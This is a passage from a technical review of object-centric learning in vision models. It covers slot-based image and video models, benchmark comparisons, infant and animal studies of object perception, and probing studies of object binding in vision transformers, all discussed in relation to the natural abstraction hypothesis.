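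The benchmark disregards the images used in pretraining, so an object category absent from the training data for the slots and decoder may still appear in ImageNet, on which DINO was pretrained. The results show that the grouping transfers, but they do not show that the whole system can find objects from categories absent from all of its training data.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Recent models improve on DINOSAUR in several ways. MUFASA uses the last four layers of the pretrained transformer instead of only the last. It runs Slot Attention on each layer, matches the slots whose masks overlap most, and combines the matched slots with a small network. Bock and colleagues show an image in which one layer merges a person and a dog, while later layers separate them but add stray patches of background. Slot-RAE instead uses a diffusion decoder that removes noise from DINOv3 features.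 Chapin and colleagues designed it to find objects and compose new scenes from slots.

GLASS and CODA (the model in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*) have the highest scores. Both build on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures, and GLASS also uses a network that writes captions. Both models' scores come from Chapin and colleagues' comparison.

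| Model | mBO, PASCAL VOC | mBO, COCO objects | mBO, COCO categories | FG-ARI, COCO | Learned from captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR (transformer decoder) | 44.0 | 31.6 | 39.7 | 34.1 | No |
| SPOT | 48.1 | 34.7 | 44.3 | 37.8 | No |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 51.3 | 34.8 | 45.5 | 35.6 | No |
| Slot-RAE | 50.1 | 32.3 | 38.1 | – | No |
| FT-DINOSAUR | – | 36.3 | – | 48.8 | No |
| CODA | 55.4 | 36.6 | 41.4 | – | Yes |
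| GLASS | 58.9 | 40.6 | 48.5 | – | Yes |

Chapin and colleagues describe GLASS and CODA as weakly supervised, which matters for the question of natural abstractions. Captions name the things that people notice, so a model that benefits from them may have learned human ideas of what counts as an object through language. Its success is weaker evidence that images alone lead a learner to the same ideas. However, captions may not be necessary for CODA's score on COCO, since FT-DINOSAUR comes within 0.3 points of it without them. Chapin and colleagues leave FT-DINOSAUR out of their comparison. It also uses larger images than the original DINOSAUR. In a smaller version of the model, raising the resolution from 224 to 518 pixels increased mBO from 32.0 to 35.6, so much of FT-DINOSAUR's advantage over the original comes from finer masks.

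Bock and colleagues report that adding MUFASA to SPOT gives the best results on MOVi-C, with an FG-ARI of 67.8 and an mBO of 49.2. Their table lists an FG-ARI of 55.7 for DINOSAUR with its transformer decoder, but DINOSAUR with an MLP decoder had already reached 68.6 in 2022. The mBO is better than that of both DINOSAUR versions, by about 10 points over the MLP version and 7 over the transformer version. On COCO, MUFASA hardly changed SPOT's mBO for objects and lowered its FG-ARI by 2.2 points.

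On MOVi-E, changing the number of slots changes FG-ARI more than several years of new models have. DINOSAUR's FG-ARI is 65.1 with 24 slots and 79.3 with 11, well above the best score Wizwand lists, 70.6. However, MOVi-E scenes contain 11 to 23 objects, so in most of them a model with 11 slots can't give each object its own slot. With fewer slots, DINOSAUR splits large objects less often, which raises FG-ARI, but its mBO falls from 35.5 to 32.7.

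Small objects are difficult in photographs too. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, DINOSAUR has an FG-ARI of 70.3 but an mBO of only 19.4. It finds the large cars nearby but merges the many small objects in the distance with houses. On COCO, even GLASS has an mBO of only 40.6, while a supervised segmentation network that can return any number of masks reaches 56.9. Bock and colleagues found that their model still tends to put several people in one slot, which they consider a general problem of object-centric models.

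## Motion and depth: video models, infants and newly sighted people

The models in the photograph trials learned from still images, where appearance is the only cue that parts belong to the same object. Video adds another cue, common fate, which works regardless of an object's appearance because the parts of a rigid body must move together.

### What motion reveals and what it misses

Optical flow records how far the contents of each pixel shift between one video frame and the next. Suppose a patterned tile slides across a table while turning slowly, and a still camera films it from above. A point at (*x*, *y*), measured in pixels from the tile's centre, has the flow

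(*a* − ω*y*, *b* + ω*x*),

where *a* and *b* are the tile's shifts to the right and upwards, and ω is the small angle it turns, in radians. If *a* is 3, *b* is 0 and ω is 0.1, the centre moves 3 pixels to the right, a point 10 pixels above it moves 2, and a point 10 pixels below it moves 4. The table has no flow. Three numbers account for the motion of the whole tile, although its pattern might take hundreds to describe.

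Points on one object can have different flow, so a model can't find objects just by grouping pixels with similar flow. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) tried this with k-means clustering on flow and position. Even with each cluster started at the true centre of an object, FG-ARI was only 32.6 per cent on MOVi++, whose videos show scanned household objects in front of real backgrounds.

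Common fate also has exceptions. An object at rest has no flow, so flow can't separate it from the table. A person's forearm and torso move differently even though they belong to one body, and a separate object, such as a cup, moves with the robot gripper holding it.

When the camera moves, everything in the picture shifts. If a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels slides 10 centimetres to the right, a mug 1 metre away shifts 500 × 0.1 / 1 = 50 pixels to the left, and a wall 5 metres away shifts 10 pixels. This difference separates the mug from the wall, but only because the mug is nearer. Depth, the distance from the camera to each point, shows directly which is nearer and works for still objects. It can't separate objects where they touch, because the bottom of the mug is as far away as the patch of table under it.

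### SAVi: slots that predict motion

Kipf and colleagues extended Slot Attention to video in a model called SAVi. For each new frame, SAVi starts from the slots of the previous frame instead of random values. A small transformer adjusts these slots to predict how the objects will move and interact, and the attention step then corrects them using the new frame. A spatial broadcast decoder turns each slot into a mask and a picture of the optical flow. The input is ordinary video, but the loss compares predicted flow with true flow, so the slots don't have to reproduce texture.

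Changing the target in this way is similar to filling each object in a photograph with one colour, as Yang and Yang did. In a picture of the flow, the still background is blank and a sliding mug with a printed logo is a nearly uniform patch, which a slot can describe with little capacity. Kipf and colleagues acknowledge that flow in their videos indirectly supervises the separation of foreground from background, though not of one object from another.

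They also gave SAVi a mask, a box or a single point as a hint for each object in the first frame. They computed FG-ARI over whole videos, so a model scored lower if an object moved from one slot to another. On MOVi++, SAVi scored 77.4 per cent with boxes and 78.3 with points, but only 47.6 without hints. Two earlier video models that received no hints scored 22.7 and 32.7, because their slots mostly settled on fixed rectangles or stripes.

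SAVi also failed on MOVi++ when it was given boxes but reconstructed colours instead of predicting flow. On a simpler dataset of evenly coloured solids, it did well without flow. Motion therefore mattered where colour was a poor guide, as would be expected if models succeed on CLEVR because its cues are easy. Flow estimated by another network, trained without labels, worked about as well as flow from the simulator.

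The hints include a point on every object, so they reveal how many objects there are and roughly where they are. They can also determine whether the model groups parts together or separates them. One video contained a pair of green fists that the dataset labels as a single object. SAVi followed both fists with one slot when given one box around them, and followed each fist separately when given two boxes. It similarly separated a laptop's screen from its base. These are individual examples, but they fit the idea that a scene has several natural levels of grouping and that something other than the scene has to determine which one is used.

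A test on still images gives the best evidence that SAVi had learned more than how to outline patches of flow. Kipf and colleagues showed the trained model the first frame of each MOVi++ video twice, so that nothing moved, and gave it boxes as before, and its FG-ARI was 88.7 per cent. Training on motion had taught the network to recognise from appearance which regions belong together. SAVi also worked on unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, losing less than two points when both were new.

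Slots trained to predict flow leave out some of the information they are supposed to contain, because predicting a mug's movement requires little information about its colour. When Kipf and colleagues trained a small network to read colour, shape and material from the slots, its average accuracy was 54.6 per cent with a flow target and 85.7 per cent with a pixel target. Guessing would give about 32 per cent.

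### SAVi++: predicting depth

SAVi did much worse when most objects were at rest. *SAVi++* therefore adds depth to the prediction target, as log(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance to the camera. The logarithm gives more weight to differences in depth close to the camera. The model also has a larger encoder and is trained with random cropping to make the images more varied.

The table compares both models with a baseline that copies the first frame's boxes onto every later frame. All three receive the true boxes at the start, and all scores are percentages.

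| Method | FG-ARI, MOVi-C | FG-ARI, MOVi-D | FG-ARI, MOVi-E | mIoU, MOVi-C | mIoU, MOVi-D | mIoU, MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the boxes | 11.8 | 68.0 | 54.7 | 12.3 | 42.8 | 32.9 |
| SAVi | 77.6 | 59.6 | 55.3 | 43.1 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| SAVi++ | 81.9 | 86.0 | 84.1 | 45.2 | 48.3 | 47.1 |

Most objects in MOVi-D don't move, so copying the boxes is a strong baseline there and beats SAVi on both scores. SAVi++ beats copying on all three datasets, but by only 5.5 mIoU points on MOVi-D.

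Depth helped most on MOVi-E, where the camera moves. Training on depth alone still produced good masks on MOVi-D and MOVi-E. This makes sense because depth separates a stationary object from most of its background, while optical flow from a moving camera depends on both depth and object motion.

The same paper tests SAVi++ on Waymo Open, a collection of videos filmed from cars in traffic. The cars carried laser scanners that measured the distance to scattered points in each image, and the model learned from those points alone. Waymo Open has no masks, so the researchers trained a small network to read a box from each slot. Over ten frames (two seconds of video), these boxes had a 49.7 per cent overlap with the true boxes. Copying the boxes from the first frame gave 44.3 per cent, and a supervised model reached 67.6 per cent.

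The older SAVi reached only 10.3 per cent on these videos when it predicted depth, so the larger encoder and the cropping must account for much of the success. Depth was still an effective target when the researchers added random errors of up to 40 centimetres to the measurements. They also showed promising masks from a version without first-frame boxes, but said it was less consistent over time.

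*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reports a harsher test of SAVi++ without hints. Trained to predict flow and tested on one frame at a time, the model had an FG-ARI of 30.0 per cent on MOVi-C and 19.8 on MOVi-E. Simply dividing the image into regular blocks scores about 44 and 45. The researchers suspect that SAVi++ needs different settings to work without hints, and they did not try it with depth. Even so, these scores show how heavily the published results rely on hints that point out the objects first.

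### STEVE: video without flow, depth or hints

*Simple Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning for Complex and Naturalistic Videos* (Singh, Wu and Ahn, 2022) removed all three kinds of help. Its model, STEVE, carries slots from frame to frame as SAVi does, but reconstructs each frame with SLATE's transformer decoder. Nothing in the loss refers to motion, but the model can still benefit from it, because a slot that follows an object has several frames in which to separate it from its surroundings.

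On five of six rendered datasets, STEVE segmented individual frames better than two earlier video models, OP3 and a version of SAVi trained only to reconstruct colours. The exception was CATER, which shows moving CLEVR-like solids without complicated textures. On the harder datasets, the earlier models mostly split the image into fixed patches.

One of these sets, MOVi-Tex, comes close to the camouflage test proposed earlier for distinguishing grouping by colour from grouping by object. Every surface in a scene has the same material, so neither colour nor texture separates an object from what is behind it, though shading remains. SLATE, which processes each frame separately, failed badly on these videos, while STEVE found many of the objects. Both use the same kind of decoder and, in this comparison, the same encoder, so STEVE probably did better because it can use several frames.

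STEVE lost its advantage in a different test. *Bridging the Gap* trained it on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, then tested it on single frames, with fresh slots for each. It scored 44.3 and 44.5 per cent, about the same as a grid of blocks. Models that split images into fixed patches are weak baselines, so beating them doesn't guarantee beating the grid. The two tests also measure different abilities. STEVE may use motion when processing a video without having learned, as SAVi did with boxes, to find the same objects in a still picture.

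### Motion as a teacher on real streets

Another way to use motion is to find the few objects that are clearly moving and then train a network to recognise similar things by their appearance. Harley, Potdar and colleagues (2021) did this in *Track, Check, Repeat*, using videos that include depth measurements. They estimated the camera's movement, subtracted the flow it caused, and kept only regions that were clearly moving by themselves. These regions became training examples for two detectors, one for images and one for three-dimensional points. The detectors could then find parked cars, which became additional examples for the next round of training.

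Harley and colleagues compared this method with Slot Attention and MONet on CATER and on the KITTI street scenes. The table gives average precision for boxes in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | CATER, overlap of 0.1 | CATER, overlap of 0.5 | KITTI, overlap of 0.1 | KITTI, overlap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONet | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Slot Attention | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0 |
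| Motion method, first round | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Motion method, third round | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

On CATER, Slot Attention often located objects roughly but seldom got their extent right, and on KITTI it found almost nothing. Harley and colleagues suggest that the slot models rely on a still camera and on objects and backgrounds that look much the same throughout, conditions that hold in CATER but not in KITTI. Their own method also uses depth and a flow network trained on simulated videos with known motion, so the comparison is uneven.

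On KITTI, precision at an overlap of 0.5 was 0.03 after the first round and rose to 0.33 by the third. Motion therefore provided a starting point, but most of the precision at this threshold came from learning what moving things look like. The method accepts a new example only when one source of evidence gives extremely high confidence or several sources agree. When agreement was not required, the detectors eventually marked objects everywhere. Even with the requirement, they wrongly marked some bushes and trees as objects.

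Tangemann, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Object Learning via Common Fate*, used motion for a different purpose, to help compose new scenes. They took rough masks of moving fish from rendered aquarium videos and trained one model on the fish and another on the background. They then combined the two models to create new scenes, including some with more fish than any training video contained.

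Bao, Tokmakov and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Objects that Can Move*, trained a slot model's attention to match masks of moving regions. Its FG-ARI on KITTI was 47.1 per cent, according to *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, while DINOSAUR, trained on single frames, reached 70.3. DINOSAUR had the advantage of pretrained features, and it processed each street scene in four sections with nine slots each. The result still shows that a model can learn to separate cars without a motion signal.

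### The best video results of 2025 and 2026

Recent video models mostly follow DINOSAUR in reconstructing pretrained features, and they use time mainly to keep each object in the same slot. VideoSAUR (2023) also predicts how similar each patch's features will be to those of patches in a later frame, which provides some information about motion. SlotContrast (2025) trains each slot to be more similar to itself in the next frame than to any other slot. SmoothSA (2025) does more to prepare the slots for the first frame and uses fewer attention rounds on later frames.

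*Dual-State Slot Attention* identifies a problem with how Slot Attention handles hidden objects. When a car passes behind a bus, the car's slot matches nothing well, but Slot Attention's rescaling step still magnifies the slot's small attention weights, so the slot fills with parts of other things. The paper's model, DSSA, weakens such updates and stores an object's identity separately from its current appearance.

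Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, let the slot switch itself off instead. For each slot and frame, their model computes an activation α between 0 and 1, and sets

new slot = α × (update from this frame) + (1 − α) × (old slot).

With α at 0.05, the slot keeps 95 per cent of its old content. A low α also reduces the slot's influence on the decoder.

The scores in the table are percentages. YouTube-VIS is a varied collection of real videos, and OVIS contains crowded ones in which objects often disappear from view.

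| Model | FG-ARI, MOVi-C | FG-ARI, YouTube-VIS | mBO, YouTube-VIS | FG-ARI, OVIS | mBO, OVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | 53.3 | 49.2 | 29.9 | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| SlotContrast | 59.9 | 49.4 | 33.0 | 24.3 | 16.1 |
| SmoothSA | 69.0 | 63.0 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 19.7 |
| DSSA | 67.6 | 70.1 | 45.8 | – | – |
| TSA | 75.1 | 76.3 | 54.2 | 61.2 | 34.0 |

The table shows rapid progress, though largely the same group developed both DSSA and TSA and reported all these figures. *Dual-State Slot Attention* labels its MOVi-C comparison "conditional", the usual term for models that receive hints in the first frame. *TSA* reports the same MOVi-C scores for the older models, so its figures probably involve hints too. The YouTube-VIS comparison has no such label, so it is better evidence of object discovery without hints.

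In Nguyen and colleagues' analysis of OVIS, TSA scored 36.6 for objects that were never hidden, while the best earlier model scored 7.2. These are HOTA scores, which reflect both finding objects and keeping their identities. They attribute TSA's large lead on OVIS to its memory for hidden objects, but that memory can't directly explain this gap, so the lead may have another cause.

In a test with one random seed, adding a penalty on the number of active slots raised FG-ARI on OVIS from 31.6 to 61.0 per cent. The models had 22 slots, and spare slots make them more likely to split one object across several, so much of the gain probably comes from switching off unneeded slots.

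None of these five models predicts flow or depth, and their pretrained features already supply much of the grouping. Their success on real video is therefore not evidence that they learned to find objects from common fate.

### What moves together when pushed

A parked car and a mug on a shelf are objects even if they never move in the video. One way to include them is to define an object as anything whose parts would move together if something pushed it. *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2022) calls this a Spelke object, after the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke.

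Chen and colleagues' network, EISEN, learns from motion which pairs of points in a still image belong together, then joins the points into segments. It can also separate things that move together. Once it has learned to recognise a robot's arm, it discounts the arm's motion and treats whatever else is moving as the object the arm is holding. Chen and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods trained without labels, on both rendered scenes and real videos of robots.

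In *Discovering and Using Spelke Segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) use a trained network to predict the effects of hypothetical pushes. Their model, SpelkeNet, learns from video to predict the range of motions that could follow a given frame. The researchers specify a small movement at one point, a "virtual poke", and record which other points the model predicts will move with it. They repeat this with pokes in different directions and keep the points that consistently move together.

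SpelkeBench, assembled to evaluate SpelkeNet, is a set of natural images annotated with units that would move together. SpelkeNet did better on it than Segment Anything, a network trained on an enormous number of masks made with human help. The comparison favours SpelkeNet in one respect, because Segment Anything learned to return many kinds of region, including printed logos and patches of wall, while SpelkeBench counts only movable units. But defining units by movement also spares annotators some arbitrary decisions. For example, they can decide whether a mug's handle belongs to the mug by considering what would happen if somebody pulled it.

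This definition is close to the natural-latent account of a chair, in which two chairs become one when someone bolts them together. It still leaves some ambiguity, because a gentle push on a book moves only the book, while a push on the table under it moves both.

### Infants, chicks and newly sighted adults

In *Principles of Object Perception*, Spelke (1990) proposed that young infants divide scenes into objects using four principles, none of which involves colour or texture. An object's parts stay connected (cohesion), separate objects are not connected to each other (boundedness), objects keep their shape as they move (rigidity), and one object affects another's motion only by touching it (no action at a distance).

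The best-known evidence comes from Kellman and Spelke's *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983). They showed four-month-old infants a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block, until the infants lost interest. They then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap between them. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them. If the rod had moved back and forth behind the block, the infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had taken the rod to be complete. If it had stayed still, they showed no such preference, even though its visible ends matched in colour and lined up.

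Four-month-old infants also treated the two ends as connected when they differed in colour, texture and shape, as long as the ends moved together. The infants relied on motion when it conflicted with the other cues, a kind of conflict that CLEVR scenes never contain.

Slater, Morison and colleagues (1990), in *Newborn and Older Infants' Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, found that newborns, by contrast, looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces. The ability to see a partly hidden rod as one object might therefore be learned in the first months. But newborns see motion poorly, and Valenza, Leo and colleagues (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, found signs of this ability at birth using a flickering kind of motion that newborns can detect.

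Experimenters can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a baby. Chicks also walk within hours of hatching and follow the first conspicuous object they encounter. Regolin and Vallortigara (1995), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects by Young Chicks*, raised chicks with a cardboard triangle. The chicks later preferred a partly covered triangle to one with the corresponding piece missing. They had almost no experience of one thing hiding another, so at least some of the ability to recognize a partly hidden object seems to be inborn.

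Other abilities do depend on what the birds see. In *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience With Temporally Smooth Objects* (2018), Wood and Wood raised chicks with a single virtual object. Chicks learned to recognise it from new viewpoints if its appearance changed smoothly, but not if it jumped from one view to another.

People who gain sight late in life offer a closer comparison with slot models. In *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness*, Ostrovsky, Meyers and colleagues (2009) tested three people in India, aged 7, 13 and 29, who had been almost blind since early life. Soon after treatment, the participants divided still pictures into regions of different colour and brightness. They counted the area where two outlined shapes overlapped as an extra object, and in photographs they pointed to patches of colour and shadow as separate things. They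 separated the shapes much better when the shapes moved.

The few pictures the newly sighted people could name tended to show things that often move. In tests many months later, they were much better at dividing still images into objects.

Like the newly sighted patients, slot models such as IODINE and MONet divide photographs by colour, and SAVi does better when it can learn from motion. In both people and models, grouping by motion was followed by better grouping of still images. But three people are a very small sample, and nobody compared them with patients who saw no movement after treatment, so general practice at seeing might explain their progress. Their eyesight also remained blurred.

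Unlike slot models, these patients had handled cups, doors and animals for years and could name them by touch. They knew what objects were but still saw patches of colour. So a learner that splits a picture by colour may know what objects are, even though it can't yet find them in an image. But a slot model trained on still pictures could learn what objects are only from those pictures.

### Learning or evolution

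Infants, chicks and some neural networks all group things by common motion. This looks like the convergence between different learners that the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, but how strongly it supports the hypothesis depends on how independently each learner came to group things this way.

If infants are born with a tendency to group by motion, then it evolved through natural selection and each baby inherited it. Selection is very different from training a network, so the hypothesis would still gain support if both produced the same rule. But the infants would count as one independent case, however many were tested. Chicks would add a second only if their ancestors had evolved the tendency separately. The last common ancestor of chickens and humans lived more than 300 million years ago and may already have had it.

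These networks agree with human infants partly because their designers built human ideas about objects into them. SAVi groups by motion because its designers trained it to predict optical flow, and its hints about the objects came from people or from simulators in which the objects were already defined. EISEN and SpelkeNet take their definition of an object from research on infants.

STEVE's performance on MOVi-Tex is better evidence of convergence because the model received only video, had no motion target, and still found objects that matched their surroundings. But the model's designers chose the number of slots, and the simulator filled the scenes with rigid bodies.

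## Probes of networks that have no slots

Slots build in the assumption that a scene has separate parts. Most image networks have no slots or any other part of their architecture that reserves a vector for each object. Researchers train them to label photographs, match photographs with captions or fill in missing patches. If objects are natural abstractions, these networks should represent them anyway, because knowing which parts of a picture belong together helps with almost any visual task. But there is little reason to expect this if slot models find objects only because of their design and training scenes.

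### Object outlines in DINO

The first widely noticed evidence came in 2021 from the object outlines in DINO's attention maps. Caron and colleagues also saw such outlines with other self-supervised methods, but less clearly in convolutional networks.

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, located objects more often with the same network by comparing its patches directly. In attention, each patch has a key, a vector that affects how much weight other patches give it. For each patch, their method, LOST, counts the other patches whose keys point in a broadly similar direction. It starts from the patch with the fewest matches, adds similar patches and draws a box around the connected region. On PASCAL VOC 2012, this box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true object's box in 64.0 per cent of images, compared with 46.2 per cent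 for boxes based on DINO's attention maps.

LOST assumes that an object covers less of the picture than the background, which is usually true in photographs of one thing. It returns a single box, so it can't show whether DINO separates two neighbouring dogs. *MOST* (2023) extended the approach to several objects per image. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) applied LOST to a network trained to generate images by removing noise. LOST scored 42.5 per cent on VOC 2012 with this network, even at the best layer and noise level, so some training tasks seem to make objects much easier to find than others.

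### The same-object probe

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a network's vectors show that two patches lie on the same object. They froze DINOv2 and ran it on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They then trained a probe on pairs of patches:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b).

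Here x and y are the two patch vectors, W is a symmetric table of learned weights, b is a learned number, and σ converts the result to a probability.

The probe multiplies the two vectors because adding them isn't enough. Suppose one entry is +1 on every patch of one mug and −1 on every patch of another. The product of two patches' entries is 1 if they share a mug and −1 if they don't. The sum is 2 or −2 for patches on the same mug and 0 for patches on different mugs, and no linear probe can score both 2 and −2 high but 0 low. Li and colleagues found that linear probes did much worse. Attention also multiplies pairs of patch vectors, so the network's next layer could in principle use information in this form.

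The pairwise probe was right for 90.2 per cent of patch pairs at its best layer, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different" and 77.2 per cent for a threshold on the distance between the two vectors. Probes that first assigned each patch a category or an object identity, then compared the answers, also did worse.

Accuracy depended on how the network had been trained. The table compares large transformers of similar design.

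| Network | Training task | Accuracy (%) | Gain over always answering "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match different views of a photograph | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP | Match photographs with captions | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3 | 3.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire this ability through particular training tasks, and that the architecture alone doesn't provide it.

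They also made a picture containing two identical red cars, a similar red car and a red boat. The middle layers of DINOv2 separated the identical cars, but the later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. Information about each patch's position also became harder to read in the later layers, which is consistent with this grouping because identical patches can only be told apart by their positions.

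To test whether the signal matters to the network, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch vector that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches. They then retrained a simple segmentation layer on the shuffled vectors. Its mIoU fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent for individual objects and from 44.1 to 39.2 per cent for categories. The shuffling also raised DINO's own training loss by about 9 per cent. Replacing this part with its average over each true object instead raised mIoU for individual objects to 37.0 per cent.

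Shuffling may also destroy other information in the same part of the vector, so a fair control would shuffle an unrelated part of equal size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume information about binding is cleanly separate from information about other features. They also say they have not established that binding improves performance on later tasks, and that they tested only segmentation.

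### Position, texture and category

Two patches on one object usually lie close together, look alike and belong to the same category. A probe could therefore be accurate without any information about individual objects.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined the effect of distance. Singal is a single independent researcher, and the comparisons between training methods use only one layer and one probe per network, so these results need replication. For pairs on the same object, the probability that the probe gave to "same object" fell with the distance *d* between the patches, roughly as

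P(*d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*.

For DINOv3 on COCO, it fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart, with λ about 5.5 patches and a floor *c* of about 0.43. The probe recognised 97.5 per cent of same-object pairs on the smallest objects in ADE20K, but 61.6 per cent on the largest. Distance explains most of that drop, because pairs the same distance apart got similar scores on small and large objects.

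The floor of 0.43 is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for different objects the same distance apart. Half the training pairs came from the same object and half from different objects, so a probe with no information would output 0.5. Singal nevertheless interprets the floor as a link between patches that persists at any distance.

The probe separated two objects of the same category less accurately than two of different categories, by 13.5 points for DINOv2 and 12.5 for DINOv3. The gap hardly changed when Singal compared pairs at equal distances or objects of equal size. A simpler test that used only the similarity of the two vectors had a gap of about 5 or 6 points, so resemblance between the patches explains less than half of the effect.

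In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) controlled for texture by drawing two copies of the same coloured blob a few pixels apart. They trained probes on seven networks, and the probes on each network's best layer scored between 90 and 99 per cent, where chance is about 50. When they broke up the blobs' outlines by rotating or rearranging the patches, accuracy fell only to between 81 and 87 per cent. Continuous outlines therefore help, but much of the probes' success on identical blobs comes from other cues, probably mainly position.

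*Objects as Addresses* (2026) controls for position and category together. It compares two patches on one zebra with two patches on different zebras in the same photograph. Both pairs are separated by exactly the same distance in the same direction. The score is the chance that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Without the matching, ranking pairs by nearness alone would score 0.79 on such pairs from COCO.

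This control matters because the original probe was hardly tested on repeated objects. When the researchers reconstructed Li and colleagues' procedure, only 1.0 per cent of the pairs came from two objects of the same category. On similar pairs from PASCAL VOC, knowing only whether the categories matched was enough to score 0.948. Most of the 90.2 per cent accuracy could therefore reflect categories and backgrounds, although the picture of identical cars shows that DINOv2 also contains some information about individual objects.

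### How attention separates two zebras

With position and category controlled, the similarity of two patch vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight networks on new VOC photographs. The best attention head in each network scored 0.64 to 0.81. Heads are the attention computations that each transformer layer runs in parallel. Each head compares a patch's query with every patch's key, and these comparisons determine how the patch's attention is divided. The researchers used object labels on 102 photographs to choose the head, then tested it on others without training a probe.

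For each patch, *Objects as Addresses* calculates the average position of its attention, called its address:

address of patch *i* = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the position of patch *j* and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention it receives from patch *i*. For example, a patch that gives three-quarters of its attention to column 4 and a quarter to column 8 has its address in column 5.

Patches on one object tend to have similar addresses even when they look different. In 215 photographs of several people, the addresses in DINOv2 separated individuals with a score of 0.935 when comparing two patches that showed different body parts, such as a head and a torso. The patch vectors scored 0.651. The researchers also pasted identical copies of a zebra into a photograph. When they moved one copy, its address moved by 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's address moved by about 1.

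Each address depends partly on a small component of the query that favours one region of the image. Grouping patches by this component gave an FG-ARI of 61.5 per cent on COCO photographs with repeated objects. Grouping DINOv2's final features in the same way gave 28.9 per cent, and the trained slot model SPOT scored 35.6 per cent. However, SPOT uses the older DINO, and grouping by the query component gives only 39.8 per cent with that model. SPOT also produces better masks over COCO as a whole.

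These results suggest one reason DINOSAUR and its successors often put several people in one slot. These models mostly train slots on final-layer features, which preserve category better than individual identity.

### When information is present but unused

A powerful enough probe could learn to find objects in raw pixels, as a supervised segmentation network does, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare trained networks with untrained ones. The region-seeking part of the query scored only 0.52 to 0.54 in an untrained network, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the signal.

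The choice of probe can still change the result considerably. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information DINOv2 kept about which colours went with which shapes in images of coloured shapes. The best probe recovered 92.2 per cent of the information about which objects were present from the patch vectors, but only 48.5 per cent from the network's single summary vector. A linear probe on the summary vector recovered 14.3 per cent, and almost nothing beyond a list of the colours and shapes present. For a linear probe, the summary vector is therefore much like the earlier vector that lists red, green, apple and pear without linking each fruit to its colour.

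Even a simple probe can't show that the network uses the information that the probe finds. Huang and colleagues describe a vision-language model that combined shapes from neighbouring squares of a grid into one object. Such errors became less common when researchers supplied each square as a separate image.

Changing the signal and observing the effect tests more directly whether the network uses it. *Objects as Addresses* took a patch on person A and gave its query the region-seeking component from a patch on person B. In DINOv2, the share of attention on B minus the share on A rose from −0.50 to +0.22, while equally large changes to the rest of the query left it at −0.49. This component therefore controls where the chosen head attends. But later heads still favoured person A, so the edit didn't change which person the patch belonged to throughout the network.

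### Grouping by synchrony

Some networks without slots have a built-in mechanism for grouping. The complex-valued autoencoder that Löwe and colleagues tested against Slot Attention gives each unit a strength, which represents how far a feature is present, and an angle, which represents the object it belongs to. In a picture of a red apple and a green pear, the units for "red" and "apple" might both be at 30 degrees and those for "green" and "pear" at 200 degrees. Signals at the same angle reinforce each other, while signals at opposite angles cancel out. A later design, called rotating features, replaces the angle with a direction in more dimensions, so it can separate more objects.

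Networks of Kuramoto neurons take their name from a physical model of oscillators that fall into step. In its simplest form, the angle θᵢ of each unit changes at the rate

dθᵢ/d*t* = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is the unit's own speed and Kᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to unit *j*. A positive connection pulls two angles together, so units that respond to one object can synchronise.

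Researchers usually recover the masks by clustering the angles or directions. The architecture doesn't fix the number of objects, so success depends less on choosing that number than it does in slot models. Success here is still weaker evidence for natural abstractions than the same success in an ordinary transformer, because the designers built in a way to mark which features belong together.

### How much the networks agree

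The case for convergence is stronger than it appeared from the original probe, because MAE separates individual objects well. Its patch vectors gave poor results in Li and colleagues' test and were close to chance in Singal's. But its attention scored 0.81 on the matched zebra-style pairs, the highest of the eight networks, and a probe reached 99.0 per cent on the identical blobs. Networks trained to fill in hidden patches, match views or match captions therefore all learned some representation of individual objects. The supervised network was among the weakest on the matched pairs, at 0.65, perhaps because naming the main object in a photograph rarely requires distinguishing similar objects.

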